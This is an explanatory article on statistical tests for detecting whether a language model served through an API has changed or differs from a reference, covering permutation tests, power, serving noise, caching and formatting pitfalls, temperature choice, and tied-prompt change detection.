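# Statistical tests for whether two language models produce the same output distribution

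## What it means for two language models to have the same output distribution

A large language model takes a text, the prompt, and writes a continuation of it. It usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same model may answer the same question differently on two occasions. Checking whether two models behave alike therefore requires comparing the probabilities of their possible answers. Outsiders rarely see those probabilities and must work from samples. Statisticians use two-sample tests to decide whether a single source could have produced two sets of samples. Below, the *reference model* is the standard and the *candidate model* is the one compared with it, often a later version of the same model or a copy that another company hosts.

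Most people reach a model through an API (application programming interface), a service that accepts prompts over the network and returns text. They cannot see what runs behind it. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models served a different distribution from the model files Meta had released. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, queried 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. When they asked providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, while Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details.

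Providers announce some changes publicly, as DeepSeek did in September 2026 when it retired its V4-Flash model and said that requests under the old name would go to V4.1-Flash for the time being (DeepSeek, 2026). Other changes are accidental. *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (InfoQ, 2025) reports that users of Anthropic's Claude complained of worse answers in August and early September 2025, and that the problem at first looked like normal variation.

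This also matters to researchers, who can't repeat an experiment on a model that has since changed, and to auditors. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He et al., 2024) describes a regulator that certifies a model after a long safety evaluation and can then use only an API to check that the certified behaviour persists. It also describes a developer who keeps fine-tuning an approved model (training it further on new data) and wants early warning of drastic changes in areas the update was not meant to affect.

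### From tokens to a distribution over answers

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the program uses them to draw one token at random. It appends that token to the text and repeats until it draws an end marker or reaches a length limit. A setting called the temperature, which divides the scores before the softmax, controls how concentrated the probability is on the top token.

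The probability of a whole completion is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt x and a completion y made of tokens y₁ to y_L,

P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_{L−1}).

If a model begins its answer with "Yes" with probability 0.8, and follows "Yes" with a comma with probability 0.5, then 40% of its answers begin with "Yes,". The *output distribution* for a prompt is the list of probabilities, calculated in this way, of every possible completion. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) rightly includes the sampling settings in its definition, because the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) have different output distributions at different temperatures.

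A language model has too many possible outputs to list. Llama 3, for example, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, which allows about 10¹²⁷⁷ different strings of 250 tokens. Sampling is still feasible because, as Gao and colleagues point out, only a few tokens have substantial probability at each position in a text.

A comparison also needs prompts. Gao and colleagues formalise the choice as a distribution π over prompts; in their main experiments π gives equal weight to 25 short passages from Wikipedia that the model has to continue. Write P for the reference model and Q for the candidate. The equality hypothesis is then

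P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every completion y and every prompt x in the chosen set.

A test result applies only to the kind of prompts tested. Two models may have the same output distribution when continuing Wikipedia passages and still advise a dying patient differently, and a test that uses only Wikipedia passages can't detect that difference.

The hypothesis is about the distribution of the text, whatever produced it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the null hypothesis that the model's parameters have not changed. Different weights might yield the same distribution on the chosen prompts. The same weights can also yield different distributions, and *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that honest providers run them with different temperatures, penalties on repeated words and default instructions, usually without documenting these settings.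 Its test therefore treats a provider as honest if any one of a set of legitimate configurations could have generated the replies. Rejecting plain equality shows that the texts follow different distributions, but not that anybody swapped the model.

### Why single answers and top answers mislead

Suppose a prompt describes a patient and asks for a yes or no on whether the doctor should tell the patient a painful truth. The reference model answers yes with probability 0.84 and the candidate with probability 0.60. If we sample one answer from each model, the two answers will disagree 43% of the time (0.84 × 0.40 + 0.16 × 0.60). Two answers from the candidate alone will disagree even more often, 48% of the time (2 × 0.60 × 0.40). *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) makes the general point that each answer is a single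 random draw, so a difference between two answers may come from randomness alone.

Greedy decoding removes randomness by making each model output its most likely token at every step, but it can also hide differences between the models' distributions. Here both models would answer yes every time, and the gap of 24 percentage points would disappear. Gao and colleagues raise this objection to audits that score greedy answers on benchmarks. Such audits check whether the models' most likely next tokens match, while many users sample from the whole distribution. Greedy comparison does detect a change large enough to make a different token the most likely one.

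### A test on fifty answers

Suppose the examiner collects fifty answers from each model. The reference model's answers include 42 yeses and the candidate's include 30. The *null hypothesis* is that both sets of answers come from the same distribution and the gap of 12 is due to chance.

The *permutation test* checks this claim by shuffling the labels that record which model wrote which answer. The 100 answers together contain 72 yeses and 28 noes. If the null hypothesis is true, the labels carry no information, and every way of splitting the answers into two groups of 50 was equally likely. The test therefore splits them at random many times and records the gap between the groups each time. The *p-value* is the share of these splits in which the gap is at least as large as the one the examiner saw, in either direction.

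With yes-or-no answers, the share of random divisions that produce a gap at least as large as the observed 12 can be calculated exactly. Such a gap arises only when one group receives eight or fewer of the 28 noes, which has a probability of 0.0135, or about one in 74. At this sample size, small changes in the counts change the share considerably. It would have been 0.044 if the yeses had split 41 to 31, and 0.118 if they had split 40 to 32.

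Counting every possible labelling is impractical for longer texts and more elaborate measures of difference, so a computer shuffles the labels at random. If b of w random shuffles match or exceed the observed difference, the p-value is (b + 1)/(w + 1). With 9,999 shuffles of the patient data, b should be near 135 and the p-value near 0.0136. The added one counts the real labelling, which is also one of the possible labellings, and *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves the conditions under which the formula is exact. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) reports that leaving it out understates p-values by about one divided by the number of shuffles and can produce a p-value of exactly zero, which is impossible with a full enumeration. Rauba and colleagues include the correction, but Chauvin and colleagues give the formula for log-probability tracking as b/w. The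 difference is tiny with thousands of shuffles, but a p-value of zero remains significant after any later correction for having run many tests.

The shuffle is valid only if the pooled answers are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint probability. Rauba and colleagues warn that the raw answers are exchangeable but similarity scores between pairs of answers are not, because scores that share an answer are correlated. The program must therefore shuffle the answers first and then recompute the scores. An examiner who can collect more samples can instead draw new pairs of sample sets from the reference model and measure how large a gap arises by chance. Gao and colleagues did this in their simulations, and note that shuffling avoids the extra sampling but may reduce the test's power.

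The examiner fixes a threshold in advance, commonly 0.05, and reports a difference when the p-value falls below it. The *false-alarm rate* is the probability of reporting a difference when the two distributions are the same. It can't exceed the threshold, but it can be lower. With 72 yeses in the pile, it is 4.4% rather than 5%, because the gap can change only in steps of two and the smallest gap with a p-value below 0.05 is 10.

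*Power* is the probability that a test reports a difference when one of a stated size exists. If the true rates of yes are 84% and 60%, a test with fifty answers per model detects the difference about 70% of the time. If they are 84% and 76%, it does so only about 10% of the time, and a result of "no difference found" is then almost no evidence that the models are the same. A low false-alarm rate is easy to achieve without power, since a test that never reports a difference has a rate of zero. *API-TAIL* adapted two earlier tests so that both would tolerate a wide range of honest settings. On short replies, neither raised a false alarm in more than 0.5% of audits of any honest endpoint, but with 200 requests neither had any power to detect a provider that answered a tenth of them with a substitute model.

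The p-value of 0.0135 is calculated by assuming that the two models are the same, so it cannot be the probability that they are. It also does not measure the size of the difference, which is estimated at 24 percentage points. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found both misreadings widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

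### What the examiner can see

Black-box access, the lowest level, lets an auditor send prompts and read the replies. Grey-box access adds some of the token probabilities, and white-box access provides the full weights. These definitions vary somewhat: *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) also counts some views of the network's internal activity, and permission to fine-tune, as grey-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that outside evaluators often get only text, at the developer's discretion. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, Chauvin and colleagues obtained token probabilities from 164 of the 710 endpoints they could reach (23%), and only for the five to twenty most likely tokens.

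An examiner who could see that the two models' probabilities of "yes" were 0.84 and 0.60 would hardly need to collect fifty answers. A statistical test is still necessary, though, because the probabilities that providers return vary between identical requests. An examiner who has the weights can also compute the probability of any text, including text that another model wrote.

An examiner often has more access to one model than to the other. When the reference model's weights are public, the examiner may have the full model, while the candidate is available only through an API that returns text. The rank-based test makes use of this difference. As *DiFR* (2025) describes it, the test takes one completion per prompt from the API, typically compares it with 100 from the local reference model, and ranks them using the local model's probabilities. The kernel test of Gao and colleagues, which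 measures distance by maximum mean discrepancy, needs only samples from both models.

More queries can sometimes make up for less access, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained small neural networks to carry out three kinds of audit while varying access, queries and computing power. Queries and computing power mattered more than access for estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups. Access was decisive for catching a developer who reports the model's response to some other input. None of the three audits compared two output distributions, so the result applies to model comparison only by analogy.

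### Four things an examiner may want to know

The equality hypothesis suits the broadest aim, which is to detect any change at all. Tests of it can be very sensitive. Chauvin and colleagues detected a single step of fine-tuning from the probabilities of one output token, using only the letter "x" as the prompt. But such a detection doesn't show what changed or whether the change matters.

An examiner may care only about differences in meaning. Rauba and colleagues give the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy", which a doctor would treat as the same advice despite the different wording. Their test scores answers by similarity of meaning, so it cannot detect differences that the score ignores.

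A change in one behaviour is narrower still. Richter and colleagues score each answer from 0 to 1 for a behaviour such as toxicity, then compare the distributions of scores. The patient example belongs here, since it reduces every answer to a yes or a no. It also shows that a test can be sensitive to change in general without being sensitive to changes in values. New hardware might alter the token probabilities after "x" enough for a test to detect, while the advice about the patient stays at 84% yes. A fall from 84% to 76% is a *value-relevant shift*, a change in how often the model treats honesty as the right course, and a test using fifty answers from each model would usually miss it.

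The remaining aim is to show that two models' output distributions differ by less than a margin fixed beforehand. A large p-value from an ordinary difference test doesn't show this, because it can also occur when the models differ but there are too few samples to detect the difference. In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the models differ by at least the margin, so rejecting it is evidence that they are close enough. A regulator who wants assurance that a certified model still behaves as it did when it was certified needs this kind of test.

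## Collecting comparable samples and ruling out false alarms

All four aims call for two sets of answers that differ only in which model produced them.

### Collecting the answers

The examiner first fixes the prompts and everything else sent to the model with them, including the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions and comes before the user's message. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 to three changes in the software around the model. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and added a system-prompt line that limited most final answers to 100 words. That line caused a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The API was unaffected, so an examiner who compared it with Claude Code could have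 found a difference even though both ran the same model.

Two models can receive different text from the same message because software wraps each message in a chat template that marks where the user's turn begins and ends. Gao and colleagues checked for this by comparing the prompt token count each API reported with the count for their own version of the prompt. The counts differed for Llama 3.1, whose default template inserts the current date, but matched once they used the Llama 3 template instead. By October 2024, the provider Together AI had started inserting the date too, so the same question reached its model in a slightly different form each day.

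Both models also need the same sampling settings, including the temperature, the length limit and any truncation. Top-k truncation limits sampling to the k most likely tokens. Top-p truncation limits it to the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If the reference model runs with top-p at 0.95 and the candidate runs without truncation, the candidate will sometimes produce tokens that the reference can't. Gao and colleagues used no truncation and capped answers at 50 or 250 tokens, depending on the task. Stating every setting in the request is the safest approach.

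Each answer should come from its own request in a new conversation, because a second answer in the same conversation depends on the first, which is now part of the prompt.

The examiner then queries the two models in interleaved order, preferably a random one. If all the reference answers came from Monday and all the candidate answers from Tuesday, anything the provider changed overnight would look like a difference between the models. Gao and colleagues aimed to collect 250 completions per prompt within 24 hours, but rate limits and failed requests caused delays. They collected their Wikipedia samples from one Llama 3.1 endpoint, hosted by Groq, on eleven days between August 1 and 26, 2024. A change to the endpoint during that period would have mixed two distributions in those samples.

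Interleaving is impossible when the reference is an old version that the provider has withdrawn. The examiner must then have saved reference answers in advance, ideally over several days so that they include day-to-day variation.

Answer caches are another hazard. In 2024 Fireworks AI disclosed that it used semantic caching, which reuses a stored answer when a new prompt resembles an earlier one. Long answers that repeat word for word at a temperature of 1 may have come from such a cache. Prompt caching is usually harmless here, because it reuses only the computation on the prompt and the model still draws a new answer. If customers can't turn answer caching off, the examiner can add a short random string to each prompt, as long as both models receive the same strings.

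Finally, the examiner stores the raw text of every reply, with the time, the settings and the model name that the API returned. The examiner also records failed requests. If long answers time out more often on one service, dropping the failures will make that model look terser than it is.

### What happens when answers are not independent

The permutation test treats fifty answers as fifty independent draws. If some are copies, the share of yeses varies more from sample to sample than it does across the shuffles, and the false-alarm rate rises. Suppose a cache serves each of the candidate's answers five times, while the reference model generates every answer afresh. Compared with independent answers, the variance of the candidate's share of yeses is then five times as large, and the variance of the gap between the models is three times as large. In a large sample, a test with a 5% threshold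 would report a difference between two identical models about 26% of the time. Collecting more answers wouldn't lower that rate if each one still appeared five times.

Weaker links between answers cause the same problem to a lesser degree. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) reports that routing in Anthropic's service was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong kind of server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Fifty answers from one session might therefore share one server's fault. Collecting answers in separate sessions at different times reduces this risk.

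Answers to the same prompt also resemble each other more than answers to different prompts do. The simplest way to account for this is to collect equal numbers of answers to each prompt from both models and shuffle the model labels only among answers to the same prompt. Each shuffled group then contains the same mix of prompts as the original groups.

### Serving noise

An API can return different token scores for identical requests even when the model hasn't changed. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding when added to such a large number, but it evaluates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A language model performs many long additions for every token, so changes in their order can change the scores.

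In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that a model's scores for the same input vary mainly because servers process requests from many users together, in batches whose size depends on how busy the server is. When the batch is small, the software may split a single long sum among several processors inside the GPU, the type of chip that runs most language models, to keep them all working, whereas in a large batch each processor can do whole sums by itself. The two methods add the numbers in different orders and so round differently. An identical batch would produce identical scores, but users can't control what other people send. A common earlier explanation was that the processors finish their parts of a sum in an unpredictable order, but repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time.

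To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab prompted a large Qwen3 model with "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, where the model should always choose the most likely token. The 1,000 responses included 80 distinct versions. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Capping the responses at 50 tokens would have hidden this variation.

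The researchers then rewrote the routines for the three operations that involve long sums so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate trial with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 seconds with the first version and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for serving language models, built on this work.

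Batch-invariant computation guarantees identical results only on the same hardware and software. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the GPUs can also change answers significantly. In reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, a rounding difference in the first few tokens can lead to a different chain and affect accuracy. Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, and *DiFR* notes that other users' tokens can influence which parts a given token reaches. *DiFR* predicts that statistical checks will remain necessary because companies use different chips and software.

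Serving noise matters far more for tests on token probabilities than for tests on sampled text. Chauvin and colleagues recorded the scores that GPT-4.1 returned for the prompt "x" over two weeks and found that they fluctuated around an average. Any test on token probabilities has to allow for this fluctuation, so in their laboratory experiments they imitated it by mixing their 16 test prompts with 48 random ones. They didn't do this for tests on sampled text, because at temperatures above zero the intended randomness far outweighs the serving noise. For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 0.5001 and 0.4999, a rounding difference can reverse the greedy choice, but it barely changes how often sampling picks each token.

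### Faults in serving

Serving can also change a model's answers much more than rounding does. The complaints about Claude in August and September 2025 had three separate causes, all in Anthropic's infrastructure. A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. A misconfiguration on Google's TPU chips occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been rare, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. A compiler bug could exclude the most likely token, but only for certain batch sizes and configurations.

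The routing error began on August 5 and at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*. InfoQ reports that it affected 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. An examiner who sent 250 requests could have expected about two to be misrouted in early August, too few for most tests to detect, and 40 in the worst hour. The rate also depended on which service handled the requests. On Amazon's Bedrock, the share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted never rose above 0.18%.

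Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes", according to the company's explanation (quoted in Willison, 2025). An evaluation that scores only the final result can't detect an error that the model corrects along the way, but a test on the whole text might, given enough samples.

Repeating a comparison on another day or through another provider helps distinguish a serving fault from a new model, but it doesn't always work. In Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the first bug lasted from August 5 to September 4, so a second test a week later could easily have given the same result.

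### One missing space

A trivial formatting difference can affect a test more than a serious fault does. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu and colleagues compared a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face with their own copy. One test they used, the kernel test of Gao and colleagues, scored the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where their characters matched. With ten answers to each of ten prompts per trial, this test reported a difference in 100% of trials, while the rank-based test did so in only 19%.

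Hugging Face's service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character one place to the left. In a position-by-position comparison, "The cat" with a leading space and "The cat" without one don't match anywhere. When the researchers put the space back, the rejection rate fell from 100% to 21%.

Chauvin and colleagues found a similar case while monitoring a model on the provider Chutes. The tokens in the replies changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the service converted tokens to text.

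The examiner should choose cleaning rules before looking at the results and apply them to both models. Removing a leading space is safe for most prose, but removing all extra spaces can change what a Python program does, because indentation is part of the code. If a difference disappears after cleaning, the examiner can use the raw text to report exactly what it was.

### Comparing a model with itself

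Running a *same-model comparison* first can expose many of these problems. The examiner runs the whole procedure many times on two sets of samples from one unchanged model and counts the false positives. With a significance threshold of 0.05, no more than about 5% of runs should produce one.

Zhu and colleagues ran three models on two kinds of Nvidia GPU, the A6000 and the A100, and tested each model against itself. Besides the rank-based and kernel tests, they tried a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The table gives the share of 500 trials in which each test reported a difference.

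| Model | Rank-based test | Kernel test | Kolmogorov–Smirnov test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.4% | 14.2% | 0.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 5.8% | 13.8% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.0% | 8.4% | 0.0% |

If the true rate were 5%, the result of 500 independent trials would typically fall within about one percentage point of it. Rates of 5.8% and 6.0% are consistent with that, but 14% is too high. In the Mistral case, the kernel test still rejected in 21% of trials after the researchers restored the space, compared with 14% for the same model on two GPUs, so a small difference may have remained.

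A high rate could mean either that the hardware slightly changes the distribution or that the procedure raises too many alarms even when nothing differs. Running both sets of samples on the same machine helps to tell which. Gao and colleagues compared each of eight full-precision models with itself and found rates between 4% and 7%, so a kernel test's false alarm rate can stay close to its threshold. But they computed their p-values from fresh reference samples instead of shuffles, so their result doesn't settle what caused the 14%.

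If the false alarm rate stays high on one machine, the examiner should look for cached answers, linked sessions or labels shuffled across prompts. If it drops to about 5%, hardware differences are causing the false alarms, and the threshold should allow for them. To set a new threshold, the examiner can compare the model with itself many times across all the hardware they are willing to accept, record the test statistic each time, and use the value that 95% of the results stay below.

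A test that rarely raises false alarms can also miss real differences. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test almost never raised a false alarm, but it detected a deviating Llama endpoint at the provider Nebius in only 43% of trials, compared with 96% for the rank-based test and 94% for the kernel test.

The comparison has to be repeated to be informative, because a test whose true false-alarm rate is 14% will still pass a single run 86% of the time.

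### Allowing several acceptable references

Sometimes more than one version of the reference model is legitimate. Meta's Llama models can run at full precision, which uses 32 bits for each number, or at half precision, which uses 16 bits and less memory. Gao and colleagues considered both acceptable when they audited commercial endpoints. Their null hypothesis was that the candidate's distribution Q equals either P₁ (full precision) or P₂ (half precision). They tested the candidate against each reference separately and rejected the null hypothesis only if both p-values fell below the threshold α.

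This rule keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α:

If Q = P₁, then Pr(p₁ < α and p₂ < α) ≤ Pr(p₁ < α) ≤ α.

If Q = P₂, then Pr(p₁ < α and p₂ < α) ≤ Pr(p₂ < α) ≤ α.

The first inequality in each line holds because two events can't happen together more often than either happens alone. The argument works for any number of references and needs no correction for running several tests. It also doesn't require the p-values to be independent, which matters because both tests use the same candidate answers.

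Pooling the reference samples would not achieve the same thing. The null hypothesis would then be that the candidate matches the mixture, and an honest provider that always used half precision would fail the test.

The rule reduces power, because a deviating candidate must now fail every test. If each of two tests detects it 80% of the time, both detect it between 60% and 80% of the time, depending on how correlated their results are. The loss is small when the references are almost alike, as with full and half precision, which the kernel test has little power to tell apart.

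Adding a looser reference reduces the test's power much more. With about ten samples per prompt, the kernel test distinguished Llama 3 8B at full precision from an 8-bit version 79% of the time. If an examiner also accepted the 8-bit version as a reference, a provider serving it would fail at most 5% of the time.

*DiFR* shows the same trade-off with a different method, which checks whether each token matches the one a trusted copy of the model would have chosen with the same random seed. The paper sets its alarm threshold from a pool of acceptable set-ups with different GPUs and software. For two of the three models tested, pooling made almost no difference. For the third, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the paper's standard score could no longer reliably detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. The pool already excluded one supposedly honest program, because it deviated about as much as a set-up that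 stored part of the model's working memory in 8-bit numbers.

Pooling also gives a weaker guarantee than testing against each reference separately. If five set-ups contribute equally to the pool and the threshold allows false alarms in 1% of cases overall, one set-up could account for all of them and have a false-alarm rate of 5%.

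## Choosing the temperature

Both models need the same temperature, but the examiner still has to choose which one. If token i has the score zᵢ, the softmax at temperature T gives it the probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Dividing one token's probability by another's cancels the sum and leaves

pᵢ/pⱼ = exp((zᵢ − zⱼ)/T).

At a given temperature, the odds between two tokens therefore depend only on the gap between their scores. Halving the temperature squares those odds. Suppose the reference model in the patient example answers with a single token, yes or no, and the 84% figure was for T = 1. Its odds of answering yes are then 5.25 to 1. At T = 0.5 the odds rise to about 27.6 to 1, so it answers yes 96.5% of the time. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software treats that setting as greedy decoding.

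### Equality at one temperature and at all others

Suppose two models give every token the same probability at some positive temperature. Taking logarithms of the odds gives

zᵢ − zⱼ = T × log(pᵢ/pⱼ),

so every gap between scores is the same in both models. The scores themselves can differ only by a constant added to all of them, which the softmax cancels. The two models must then agree at every other temperature too. The argument extends to whole completions, because without truncation every possible beginning of an answer has some probability, and the models must agree on the next token after each one.

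The argument fails under truncation, which discards tokens whose scores might differ. For example, if one model answers "yes" 84% of the time at T = 1 and another does so 90% of the time, their rates at T = 0.5 are 96.5% and 98.8%. Adding top-p sampling at 0.95 then removes "no" from both models' options, so both always answer "yes". Greedy decoding is the extreme case, because it keeps only the top token.

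An examiner who only wants to know whether two distributions are equal can test the same hypothesis at T = 0.5 or T = 1, but may need far more answers to reject it at one temperature than at the other.

### The signal in one answer

Consider a prompt with two possible tokens whose scores differ by g. The higher-scoring token has the probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/T)).

Now let an update change the gap by a small amount d. The slope of p with respect to g is p(1−p)/T, so the probability moves by about d × p(1−p)/T. A single answer, recorded as 1 for the higher-scoring token and 0 for the other, has variance p(1−p). The signal per answer is the squared movement divided by this variance:

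[d × p(1−p)/T]² / [p(1−p)] = d² p(1−p)/T².

The number of answers needed for a given power is inversely proportional to this quantity. Lowering the temperature increases the factor 1/T², because the same change in scores shifts the odds more, but it decreases p(1−p) as one token gets most of the probability.

When two tokens' logits differ by 2.2, the less likely token has a probability of 10% at T = 1 and 1.2% at T = 0.5. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the signal by almost half, so T = 1 is the better choice. When the logits differ by 0.02, the tokens are nearly tied, and T = 0.1 gives about 100 times as much signal as T = 1. If an update widens that gap by 0.05, the top token's probability rises from 50.5% to 51.7% at T = 1, but from 55.0% to 66.8% at T = 0.1. Detecting the change with 80% power takes about 25,000 answers from each model at T = 1 and about 260 at T = 0.1.

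The table gives the signal per answer for a very small change, relative to the signal at T = 1 for the same gap.

| Temperature | Gap of 2.2 | Gap of 0.02 | Exact tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.0000003 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.01 | practically 0 | 4,200 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | practically 0 | 0.008 | 1,000,000 |

For any nonzero gap g, the signal peaks at a temperature of about g/2.4, where the minority answer has a probability of roughly 8%. That peak temperature is 0.92 for the gap of 2.2 and 0.008 for the near tie. A long answer contains many tokens with different gaps, so no single temperature is best for all of them. Gao and colleagues sampled at T = 1, and Zhu and colleagues used T = 0.5 in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*.

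### Why ties matter

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin and colleagues extend this calculation to a full vocabulary. They treat an update as a small step in some direction h through the space of the model's weights. A matrix of derivatives, J, converts changes in the weights into changes in the scores. For the first token of the answer, the squared signal-to-noise ratio is

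SNR² = (1/T²) × hᵀ Jᵀ Σ(p) J h, with Σ(p) = diag(p) − ppᵀ.

The product Jh lists how fast each token's score changes along the step. The expression equals the variance of those changes, with each token weighted by its probability, divided by T². If an update raises every score equally, the variance is zero and the output distribution doesn't change. For two tokens whose score changes differ by d, the variance is d²p(1−p), which gives the formula for the two-answer case.

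This ratio sets a limit on every possible test. For a small step of size ε and a large number n of answers, the best test with a 5% false-alarm rate misses the change with a probability of about

Φ(1.645 − ε√n × SNR),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. To reach 80% power, ε√n × SNR has to be about 2.49. The calculation assumes that the examiner knows the reference distribution exactly, so a comparison of two samples needs more answers.

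The paper's main theorem gives the limit of the ratio as the temperature T approaches zero. If a single token has the highest score, the probabilities of all the others shrink exponentially in 1/T, much faster than 1/T² grows, so the ratio goes to zero. If two or more tokens tie for the highest score, they share the probability equally in the limit. The variance then approaches a fixed value while 1/T² keeps growing, so the ratio goes to infinity. The only exceptions are updates that change all the tied scores by the same amount, and an update in a random direction has zero probability of doing so.

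The theorem covers very small changes. A larger change can make a different token the most likely even where there was no tie, and a comparison at T = 0 will then detect the change.

A tied prompt is one where two or more tokens tie for the highest score. Chauvin and colleagues call it a border input. Exact ties would practically never occur if scores could take any real value, but the researchers observed many, which they attribute to rounding and serving noise. In the 16-bit number format bf16, for example, values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so scores of 20.01 and 20.04 would both be stored as 20.

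### Finding tied prompts and testing with them

The method built on this theorem, B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), needs only the first token of each answer. In the search stage, the examiner sends many very short prompts at the lowest available temperature, three times each, and keeps those that produce more than one distinct token. If two tokens are tied, each with a 50% chance of appearing, three attempts produce both 75% of the time. If 1% of candidate prompts have such a tie, finding one takes about 399 requests on average with up to three attempts per prompt, 400 with up to two and 456 with up to four. Allowing four attempts requires fewer requests than allowing three only if more than three quarters of the candidates are tied.

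The examiner next samples each tied prompt many times and records which tokens appear. To check for a change later, the examiner samples the same prompts again. In the simplest version of the test, any token that appears in only one set of answers counts as evidence of a change.

Suppose a prompt has two equally likely tokens and the examiner holds 50 reference answers. If an update breaks the tie, every new answer will be the same token. The test misses this only if all 50 reference answers were that token as well, which has a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. False alarms are a bigger problem. For k equally likely tokens, n₁ reference answers and n₂ new ones, the false-alarm rate on one prompt is at most

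k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂.

With two equally likely tokens and three new answers per prompt, an unchanged model gives three identical answers 25% of the time, which raises a false alarm. A check of five such prompts would raise at least one false alarm 76% of the time. Collecting eight new answers per prompt would reduce that to about 4%.

In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues still used three new answers per prompt, but with a graded measure, the total variation distance, averaged over five prompts. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the token frequencies in the two sets of answers. If the reference answers split evenly between two tokens, three identical new answers give a distance of 0.5, and a two-to-one split gives 0.17. An unchanged model averages 0.5 only when it gives three identical answers to each of the five prompts, which happens about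 once in 1,024 checks.

The even split is an idealisation. At T = 0 the software isn't meant to draw tokens at random, so the variation may come entirely from serving noise, which could strongly favour one of the tied tokens. Three new answers would then often lack the rarer token even though nothing had changed. Comparing the model with itself on the chosen prompts will show how often this happens. A server with batch-invariant computation may lack this noise, and so could return the same token every time, even for an exact tie. The examiner would then have to search at a small positive temperature.

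### Results on altered models and commercial endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on nine open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, using TinyChange, a benchmark of model copies altered by controlled amounts. They tried 20,000 short prompts on each model and found between 105 and 1,182 tied prompts. OLMo 2 7B began every answer with the same token, so they used its second token instead.

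Accuracy here is ROC AUC, the probability that the test statistic is higher for a randomly chosen altered model than for an unaltered one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. B3IT averaged 0.9 and cost $2.2 a year, assuming hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices. The next-best method that uses only text, the kernel test of Gao and colleagues run at T = 0, reached 0.61 at that cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT still scored 0.87 on models altered by a single step of fine-tuning.

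Running the kernel test at T = 0 makes the comparison fairer, since B3IT's advantage then can't be due to low temperature alone. Spreading requests over several tied prompts also helped, with ten answers to each of five prompts giving better results than fifty answers to one. An examiner who uses the method still has to set a threshold, because an AUC of 0.9 doesn't determine the false-alarm rate.

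Tied prompts were common on commercial services. The researchers searched 131 inexpensive endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers. They found at least one tied prompt on 73% of the endpoints with 1,000 candidate prompts, and on 76% with 2,000. Including endpoints that had to produce some reasoning before answering raised the share to 78%. Two endpoints didn't expose their reasoning, so the researchers couldn't see the first token.

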